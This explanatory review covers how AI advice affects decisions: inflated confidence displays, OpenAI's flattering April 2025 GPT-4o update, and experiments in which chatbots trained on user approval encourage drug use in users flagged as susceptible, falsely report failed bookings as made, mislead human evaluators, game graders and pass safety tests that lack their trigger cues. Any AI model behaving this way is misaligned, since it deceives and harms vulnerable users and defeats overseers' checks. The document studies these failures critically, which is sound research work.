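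A good argument for doing this is that people use the figure to make a decision, and they can decide worse with an accurate figure they predictably misread than with an inaccurate one. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment rarely switched from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's right one, and a bolder display might have persuaded them to correct more mistakes. Patients would probably care more about getting the right diagnosis than about whether the number on the doctor's screen was accurate.

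The objection is that the display deceives its users even when it helps them. They wrongly believe that the AI is right 95% of the time in such cases. They have not agreed to the adjustment, and they can't allow for it because they don't know about it. They may also use the figure for something the designer did not consider. For example, a doctor might order a further test at 80% confidence but skip it at 95%.

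The deception also does the most harm to users who take the figure at face value. Suppose another user is well calibrated and 90% sure of A, and the AI again recommends B with a true confidence of 80%. A is right in about 69% of these cases. This user would keep A if shown the true 80%, but would switch to B, the worse answer, if shown 95%. Adjusting the figure separately for each user could avoid this error, but two doctors would then see different figures for the same scan. If users found out about the adjustment, they might discount the AI's advice even more, and the designer would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect.

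Accounts of manipulation differ on whether it includes deceiving users for their own good, but such deception needs a stronger justification than higher average accuracy. Designers could first try honest options, such as showing how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the user, or telling users that people tend to follow its advice too rarely. If those worked nearly as well, there would be little reason to display a false number.

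### Where the right answers come from

All of these methods for improving decisions need known right answers during training. The exercise study had an expert's choices, the driving simulator could calculate the shortest route, and the emails came with labels. Without right answers, developers could still measure whether an overstated confidence figure changed people's minds, but not whether their decisions improved.

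*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows how much a system might gain from learning the result of every decision. Its bandit takes the details of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI, estimates the best answer, and marks whether to trust each opinion. It then learns from the outcome. Henrique and Santos tested it on data from three earlier experiments and report 10% to 38% more reward. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed growths in the bowel from video. They were right about 85% of the time with AI advice, the AI was right 87% of the time, and the bandit was right about 96% of the time.

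That figure probably overstates what doctors would gain. No doctor saw the bandit's markings, so the comparison assumes that everyone would follow them. Many doctors also judged the same videos, so each of the 504 growths appears about 17 times in the data, and the bandit may partly have learned to recognise cases whose answers it had already seen. Henrique and Santos tried three algorithms, and a different one did best on each dataset. On the bowel data, the worst of the three did worse than the doctors did without advice.

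Their method also assumes that accurate feedback arrives immediately after each decision, which they acknowledge is often untrue. A hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and it may never find out for patients who go elsewhere. It also can't see how a treatment it did not choose would have worked.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by training the policy on old cases with established answers and using it on new ones. This is safest when the new cases resemble the old ones, but cases with established answers may be easier than those where people most need help. Buçinca and colleagues' policy also used each participant's record on earlier questions, which a real system could update only after learning whether each answer was right.

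Training for accuracy is harder when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their job, because even years later there may be no agreed right answer to train on. The developer can still find out within seconds whether the user liked the reply.

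## The GPT-4o update that passed its user tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. Users had liked this version in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains what happened. Seven months later The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly staff saw the problem beforehand.

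### From many candidates to a rollback

OpenAI builds each update from many small changes to the training process, which it tests separately and then combines. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. OpenAI's own account does not mention HH or give any figures. OpenAI says that it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns in its A/B tests, and that the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

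HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told The New York Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder, saying that some testers found the model "slightly" off and worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review.

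OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against good test results, and OpenAI relied on the results and released the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more alarming cases. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model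 receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The complaints don't prove that most users disliked HH. If 60 of every 100 people slightly prefer a new version and the other 40 hate it, it wins a side-by-side comparison 60 to 40 but still causes an uproar. A bad version may therefore have won the A/B test even though the test measured users' preferences correctly.

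The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described GG's answers as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The cases can't show how much sycophancy contributed, and HH was available for only a few days.

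### Approval as a reward and as a test

OpenAI used its users' approval for two purposes, the first of which was training. It trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people give more thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the model agree more often, including when the user is wrong.

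The second purpose was to choose which version to release. If some versions flatter more than others and users enjoy flattery, an A/B test will favour a flattering version, even though the test doesn't change the models and even if nobody trained any of them on ratings.

Because OpenAI used approval in both training and testing, the tests also could not check the training. If the ratings had made HH more flattering, an A/B test that counted ratings would record the flattery as an improvement. Tests of maths or coding would not have revealed it either, since a model can solve equations correctly and still praise a bad business plan. In this process, only the staff who talked to HH were likely to catch the problem, and OpenAI overruled them.

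According to OpenAI, the changes in the April update together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI does not explain what that signal measured or how much weight it had, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training combines a main score with users' ratings:

total reward = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user rating

A candid reply gets a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering reply gets a main score of 0.6 and a user rating of 0.8. If *w* is 0, the candid reply leads by 0.2. The lead shrinks as *w* rises, and once *w* is above 0.4, the flattering reply has the higher combined score. The model then learns to give the flattering reply, even though the main scores haven't changed.

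Changes that look harmless separately can add up. If *w* is 0.3, the candid reply still leads by 0.05. If a different change, with no user ratings involved, lowers the candid reply's main score to 0.7, that change alone leaves it ahead by 0.1. With both changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.02. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that the update combined better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. That would correspond to setting *w* too high, so the two explanations are compatible.

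OpenAI adds that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though the company has no evidence that it does so generally. In February 2026, the computer science department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that long-term conversations can cause a model to mirror the user's views (MIT EECS, 2026). If so, a test of mostly short conversations would underestimate the problem.

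OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction can discourage pushy messages, but HH also did well on return visits. People may keep coming back to a chatbot that flatters them, so measuring their satisfaction for longer would not necessarily reveal the flattery.

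### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise in response to the April decision was to treat made-up facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against a version was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and tell users about even subtle updates and their known limitations.

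OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch in some cases. Unlike most people in ordinary product tests, these volunteers would have agreed to try an unfinished version, and they could describe what bothered them. But they are unlikely to be typical users, and if OpenAI asked them only which version they liked best, it could repeat its mistake.

Outsiders have struggled to check these promises. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The next major model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

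OpenAI's reaction to this shows that the incentive remained strong. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. OpenAI also let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". That gives users more control, but those most drawn to flattery can choose the friendliest setting.

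Tests from late 2026 suggest that sycophancy persists across the industry. For a November report, UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report does not give results for each model, and describes a similar test of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations. Only ChatGPT gave way. It stopped correcting a false claim after being told that Illingworth was a scientist. That test was very small, and tests like these show only how released models behave, so they can't show whether OpenAI has ever kept its promise to hold back a version that its users liked.

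### How people respond to agreement

One bad release could result from how OpenAI happened to weight its signals. Evidence that the problem is more general comes from experiments, including three published in *Science*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often.

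On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time. The models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 points. These rates cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, typically about 885 per model. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports the gap as "49 percent more likely", which would mean a smaller rise, from 39% to about 58%.

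Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models had to choose one of two verdicts and random guessing would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time. The third set contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

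The GPT-4o version that Cheng and colleagues compared with people in their 2025 preprint dated from November 2024. Before the April update, therefore, OpenAI's model was already far more approving than people were, and HH made this tendency worse.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of this approval. In the first two, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. The table gives the estimated difference between approval and disapproval in scale points. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7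 and all the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
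| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who discussed their own conflict with the approving chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends, and they rated themselves 13% more likely to come back. Participants with an imagined conflict also wrote a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

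Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. They described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person. These participants trusted the reply more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement no more. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from its influence.

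A friendlier tone made no difference to participants' judgements either, as long as the reply's content stayed the same. But tone and content may be hard to separate in practice. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) reports that warmer chatbots are more likely to validate incorrect beliefs, particularly when users disclose that they are vulnerable. The OpenAI testers who worried about HH's tone may have noticed more of the problem than the company realised.

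The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiments is that they compared the approving chatbot with one that told participants they had behaved unacceptably, so some of the preference for the approving one may be dislike of being scolded. The versions tested against HH were presumably much milder. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was right in the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have had good reason. Nobody checked afterwards whether participants apologised or used the chatbot again.

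Other researchers have included an ordinary chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political issues that compared validating and challenging chatbots with one that had no special instructions and one that talked about cats and dogs. Hall and Hart ran a similar study on personal problems, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026 and described in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026). Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its usual settings.

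People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, so its users were getting something close to flattery even though no one had asked for it.

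Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and the learning was self-reported. Someone whose views are challenged may also write more just to defend them. As Lee points out, the study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. It does show that the result of an A/B test can depend on the question users are asked. A company would have released the validating chatbot if it had asked "Would you use this again?" but the challenging one if it had asked "Did you learn anything?"

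### Telling usefulness from flattery

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong defended the company's attention to return visits, telling The New York Times that a user's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a reasonable argument for much of what people do with a chatbot, since someone whose recipe failed or whose code crashed has a good reason to go elsewhere. OpenAI also says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored ratings altogether would miss many real faults. Agreement is not always a failure, either. A person who wants comfort after a bad day may be right to prefer the chatbot that gives it, and may have done nothing wrong.

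The argument is weakest for personal advice. A chatbot that helps someone make peace with a sister in one conversation will get fewer return visits than one that assures the user every evening that the sister is impossible. In a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use hurt them, because lonely or troubled people may use it more, but it does mean that a rise in use is poor evidence that people are benefiting.

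A company could learn more by looking at conversations where it knows the user is mistaken. In an invented example, users are right about something 60% of the time, and they give a thumbs-up to 80% of replies that agree with them and 50% of replies that correct them. A candid chatbot, which agrees only when the user is right, gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% approval. A flattering one, which always agrees, gets 80%. If the company looked separately at questions with known answers, it would see that the flattering chatbot's entire advantage came from agreeing with mistaken users instead of correcting them.

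*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a task of this kind, in which people try to discover a hidden rule. The paper argues that even a perfectly logical person who receives only confirming evidence will become more certain without getting any closer to the truth. Suppose the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "three rising even numbers". A chatbot that offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14 seems to support the guess, but both sequences also fit the real rule. The sequence 3, 8, 11 would have exposed the mistake. The user may prefer seeing only the even sequences and would end up surer of a wrong answer, so neither a rating nor a question about confidence would reveal the error.

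Personal disputes seldom have a clear right answer, but a company can still test for flattery by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each person's side. If the chatbot tells each person that the other was to blame, it is siding with whoever is asking. The company could also ask users again a month later what they did, how it turned out and whether they still think the advice was good. Many would not reply, and some would defend a decision they had already made. But if users rated a version's advice highly at first and poorly a month later, that version was probably flattering them.

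Most of these tests need access to real users and their conversations, which only the companies have. Outside researchers can instead simulate users who approve or disapprove, train a model on their feedback, and examine what it learns to do.

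## Chatbots trained on simulated user approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what chatbots learn when they are trained on user approval. It appeared the year before OpenAI released its flattering update of GPT-4o. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. Using real people would have been expensive, and hard to justify when some conversations were about drugs, theft and violence.

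### How the training worked

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- In therapy conversations, the user felt tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or drugs.
- In booking conversations, the user wanted a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight.
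- In advice conversations, the user wondered whether to do something risky, such as trying smoking.
- In political conversations, the user asked a question that revealed their opinion.

The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the model playing the user gave it. If the model gave a 70% probability to a rating of 8 and 30% to a rating of 6, the reply scored 7.4.

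In each round, the chatbot talked to a new batch of simulated users. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then used the new version for the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need anyone to compare two replies to the same message.

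Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged gambling, drug use and theft. When a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked about taking medication from work to sell, it called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of risky choices, so simulated users made those choices more often. The political chatbot agreed with even the most extreme views. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

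The researchers designed the feedback to give harmful replies high ratings, so the experiment can't show that real users would reward them. It does show how easily training leads a chatbot to such replies. The original model hardly ever gave them outside the advice conversations, and the method found them only through random variation in what the chatbot wrote.

### Two susceptible users in a hundred

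Few people in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only some users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users were only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot could tell susceptible users from the others because each conversation began with notes about the user, much like a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. In one comparison, from a version trained with 10% susceptible users, a man three days off methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him through the working week. The chatbot told him to take it when his notes described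 him as overly dependent, but challenged his belief that he needed the drug when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even without being told that they were gullible. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

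A hypothetical example with 100 users shows why training would favour this selective behaviour. Of these users, 98 rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 3, while the other two rate honest advice 3 and harmful encouragement 9.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Harmful with everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
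| Harmful only with the two | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

A company that tracked the average would see it rise from 7.90 to 8.02 and take this for a small improvement. Reading conversations might not reveal the harm either. If a large service had users in the same proportions and its staff read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none was harmful.

Ordinary safety tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, because they rarely include the cue that triggers the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests asks quiz questions with and without the user's own guess, which is very different from a conversation about relapsing. Even chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared.

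There is a limit to how well this targeting could work outside the laboratory. With the ratings in the invented example, harmful encouragement raises the expected rating only if the chance *q* that the user is susceptible satisfies

9*q* + 3(1 − *q*) > 3*q* + 8(1 − *q*)

or *q* > 5/11, about 45%. When only 2% of users are susceptible, a clue must be about 41 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise *q* that far. The researchers' clues were very reliable because they had built them into the users' profiles. Real clues would usually be weaker, though several can add up. Three independent clues would be enough if each were 3.5 times as common among susceptible users, and a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has many to draw on.

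### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The chatbots scored better on the safety tests, but the therapy chatbot still encouraged addicts, so a company that relied on those tests would have become more confident in a harmful chatbot.

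The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, whatever rating the user had given. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best.

In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user never found out about the error, and the filter usually let the conversation through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

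The filter failed for a different reason in the therapy and political conversations. It did remove most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained. A stricter filter might have helped, but it would have discarded more good conversations. Filtering also can't remove the underlying incentive, since any harmful reply the filter misses still gets a high rating.

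Reading a chatbot's reasoning is an imperfect check on its advice. When Williams and colleagues asked the therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In some cases the chatbot openly discussed manipulating people for their own benefit, which a reviewer could have caught. But the written reasons may not have produced the replies.

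### Convincing human evaluators

Williams and colleagues had no real users, but they pointed to another experiment as evidence that people are open to similar tactics. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to spot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

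One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for one. The other was to write a short program. Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they trained two reward models, which predict human judgements. One learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other was more general and learned from a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

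Real people then judged the answers from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each story question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. The table gives percentages, with changes in percentage points.

| Result | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9 to 58.5 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 31.3 to 45.7 |
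| Wrong answers approved | 41.0 to 65.1 | 46.7 to 70.2 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

The answers hardly became more accurate. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become careless. After training, the story model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

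Later work has weakened the story results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code kept only about the first tenth of a typical story. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all, so they could only favour arguments that sounded right. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

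Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, so they ran another test that kept these changes but used the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had prevented the model from improving.

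They also attribute all of the reward hacking to the missing text, but they found none in a further test where the text was still missing, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. They also counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell as the reward rose. This definition leaves out the case that worried Wen and colleagues, in which approval rises while accuracy stays flat.

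Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many companies shorten their training texts, and that real people don't have time to check long documents. The second argument is weak because their own evaluators could read the story, so the reward models were given less text than the people they were meant to imitate. The story results are best read as showing what happens when neither the language model nor the reward model scoring it has the facts.

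The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the human part of either experiment, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. Carroll, who also co-led the work on simulated users, has thus helped weaken one argument for that work's realism. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on users' feedback creates an incentive for models to mislead them, and that this has happened in real products.

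### Chai's training for engagement

One company, Chai, had already trained a chatbot on the behaviour of real users. People use its app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used these conversations to make its chatbot more engaging.

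Chai trained a reward model on millions of past replies to predict whether a user would keep talking, and whether they would press the button for a different reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method was milder than the one Williams and colleagues used because it did not change the chatbot, though Chai planned to train the chatbot directly later.

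In a 30-day A/B test, Chai compared three reward models with using none. Choosing replies that users would probably answer made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention, the share of new users still active on day 30, by 12.1%. Choosing replies that users would probably not ask to replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Combining the two predictions raised retention by 30.3%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have stayed, the combined version would have kept about 13%.

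The difference between the first two versions suggests that long conversations are not a reliable sign of satisfaction. Users may have kept talking because a reply was incomplete or provoking, whereas avoiding bad replies did more to bring them back. Chai tracked conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and return visits, but it did not report whether users became happier or lonelier, whether they wished they had spent less time in the app, or whether the chosen replies encouraged anything harmful. It also gave no separate results for vulnerable users, so the averages could hide selective harm like that seen in the simulations.

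Williams and colleagues mention a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai's platform. They think engagement training could have contributed because the published messages resemble those from their own experiments. The resemblance is a reason to investigate, but it can't show what caused the chatbot's replies or the man's death.

### From pleasing users to pleasing the grader

These experiments used small or old models, and companies now train far more capable ones on many kinds of reward at once. Such a model might learn to work out what will earn a high score in each situation. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because, when helpful behaviour earns high scores, a model that aims to score well behaves just like one that aims to help.

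The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the conversation because a model might recognise that as a test.

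They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern.

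The late version also sided with the grader more strongly than the early one on harmless choices of coding style, even when the documents said that users preferred the other style. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed much less, which fits the idea that reward training made the model more attentive to its grader and not just more obedient in general.

The method is better at detecting changes than at ranking the parties a model tries to please. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained one model specifically to please users, but it still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was an automated program, not a person pressing thumbs-up. Nobody has used this method to show that training a chatbot on users' ratings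 makes it value the rating over the user's interests.

The results add to doubts about ordinary safety tests. The therapy chatbot passed them because they lacked the clues that triggered its harmful behaviour. A reward-seeking model could pass by detecting that the test rewards honesty, then behave differently where it predicts that something else will be rewarded.

### How far simulated users can stand for real ones

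Simulated users can show that a training method will exploit a weakness if users have it, but not how many real people have it or how strongly it affects their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, because the booking tool always failed and simulated users who followed harmful advice had a good experience afterwards. In most of the conversations, the same Llama model played both the user and the chatbot, so the chatbot may partly have learned what appeals to Llama.

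*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that training a simulator to match the content of real users' messages does not necessarily make its messages harder to tell from real ones. It is still unknown whether simulators reason as people do, so even a newer simulator could sound like a lonely user but give a thumbs-up for different reasons than a real one would.

Experiments with people give some support to the simulations. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a chatbot that approved of what they had done, so some users would probably reward approval of a bad decision. It is less clear how many would reward encouragement to take drugs, or would still be pleased with a false booking once they reached the hotel. A company that collected ratings straight after the conversation would miss these later reactions, which would make its training more like the simulation.

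Researchers can also test finished models on people without training on their responses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using conversations about public policy, finance and health, and participants' decisions had real stakes. Such experiments can measure effects on people but may include very few of the users a chatbot has learned to target.

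Simulated users are more useful for finding that kind of targeting. A tester can send a chatbot the same question about relapsing many times, changing only the notes about the person asking, even trivial ones such as a favourite colour. If the chatbot gives harmful advice to some of these invented people, the company has found a serious fault, even if it doesn't know how many of its real users resemble them.

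## Models trained to persuade

The chatbots trained on simulated approval learned to win people over as a side effect. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade and tested them on real people. In these experiments, accepting the AI's advice means moving towards the opinion it argues for. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three very large studies of this kind at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities. They also checked whether the models' claims were true.

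### How the studies measured persuasion

42,357 British adults took part a total of 76,977 times between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers gave each participant one of 707 political stances, on subjects such as housing, immigration and public sector pay. Participants rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model that argued for the stance. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants had consented and knew they might talk to an AI, unlike the Reddit users on whom another team tested AI-written arguments without telling them.

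A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end, adjusted for their agreement at the start. If people who talked to the model finish at 62 and the control group at 53, the effect is 9 points. This comparison removes any change caused by being asked twice.

The first study compared 13 models of different sizes and collected conversations for training. The second tested the training, and the third applied it to four commercial models. Reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved people by 2.9 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the conversations remained.

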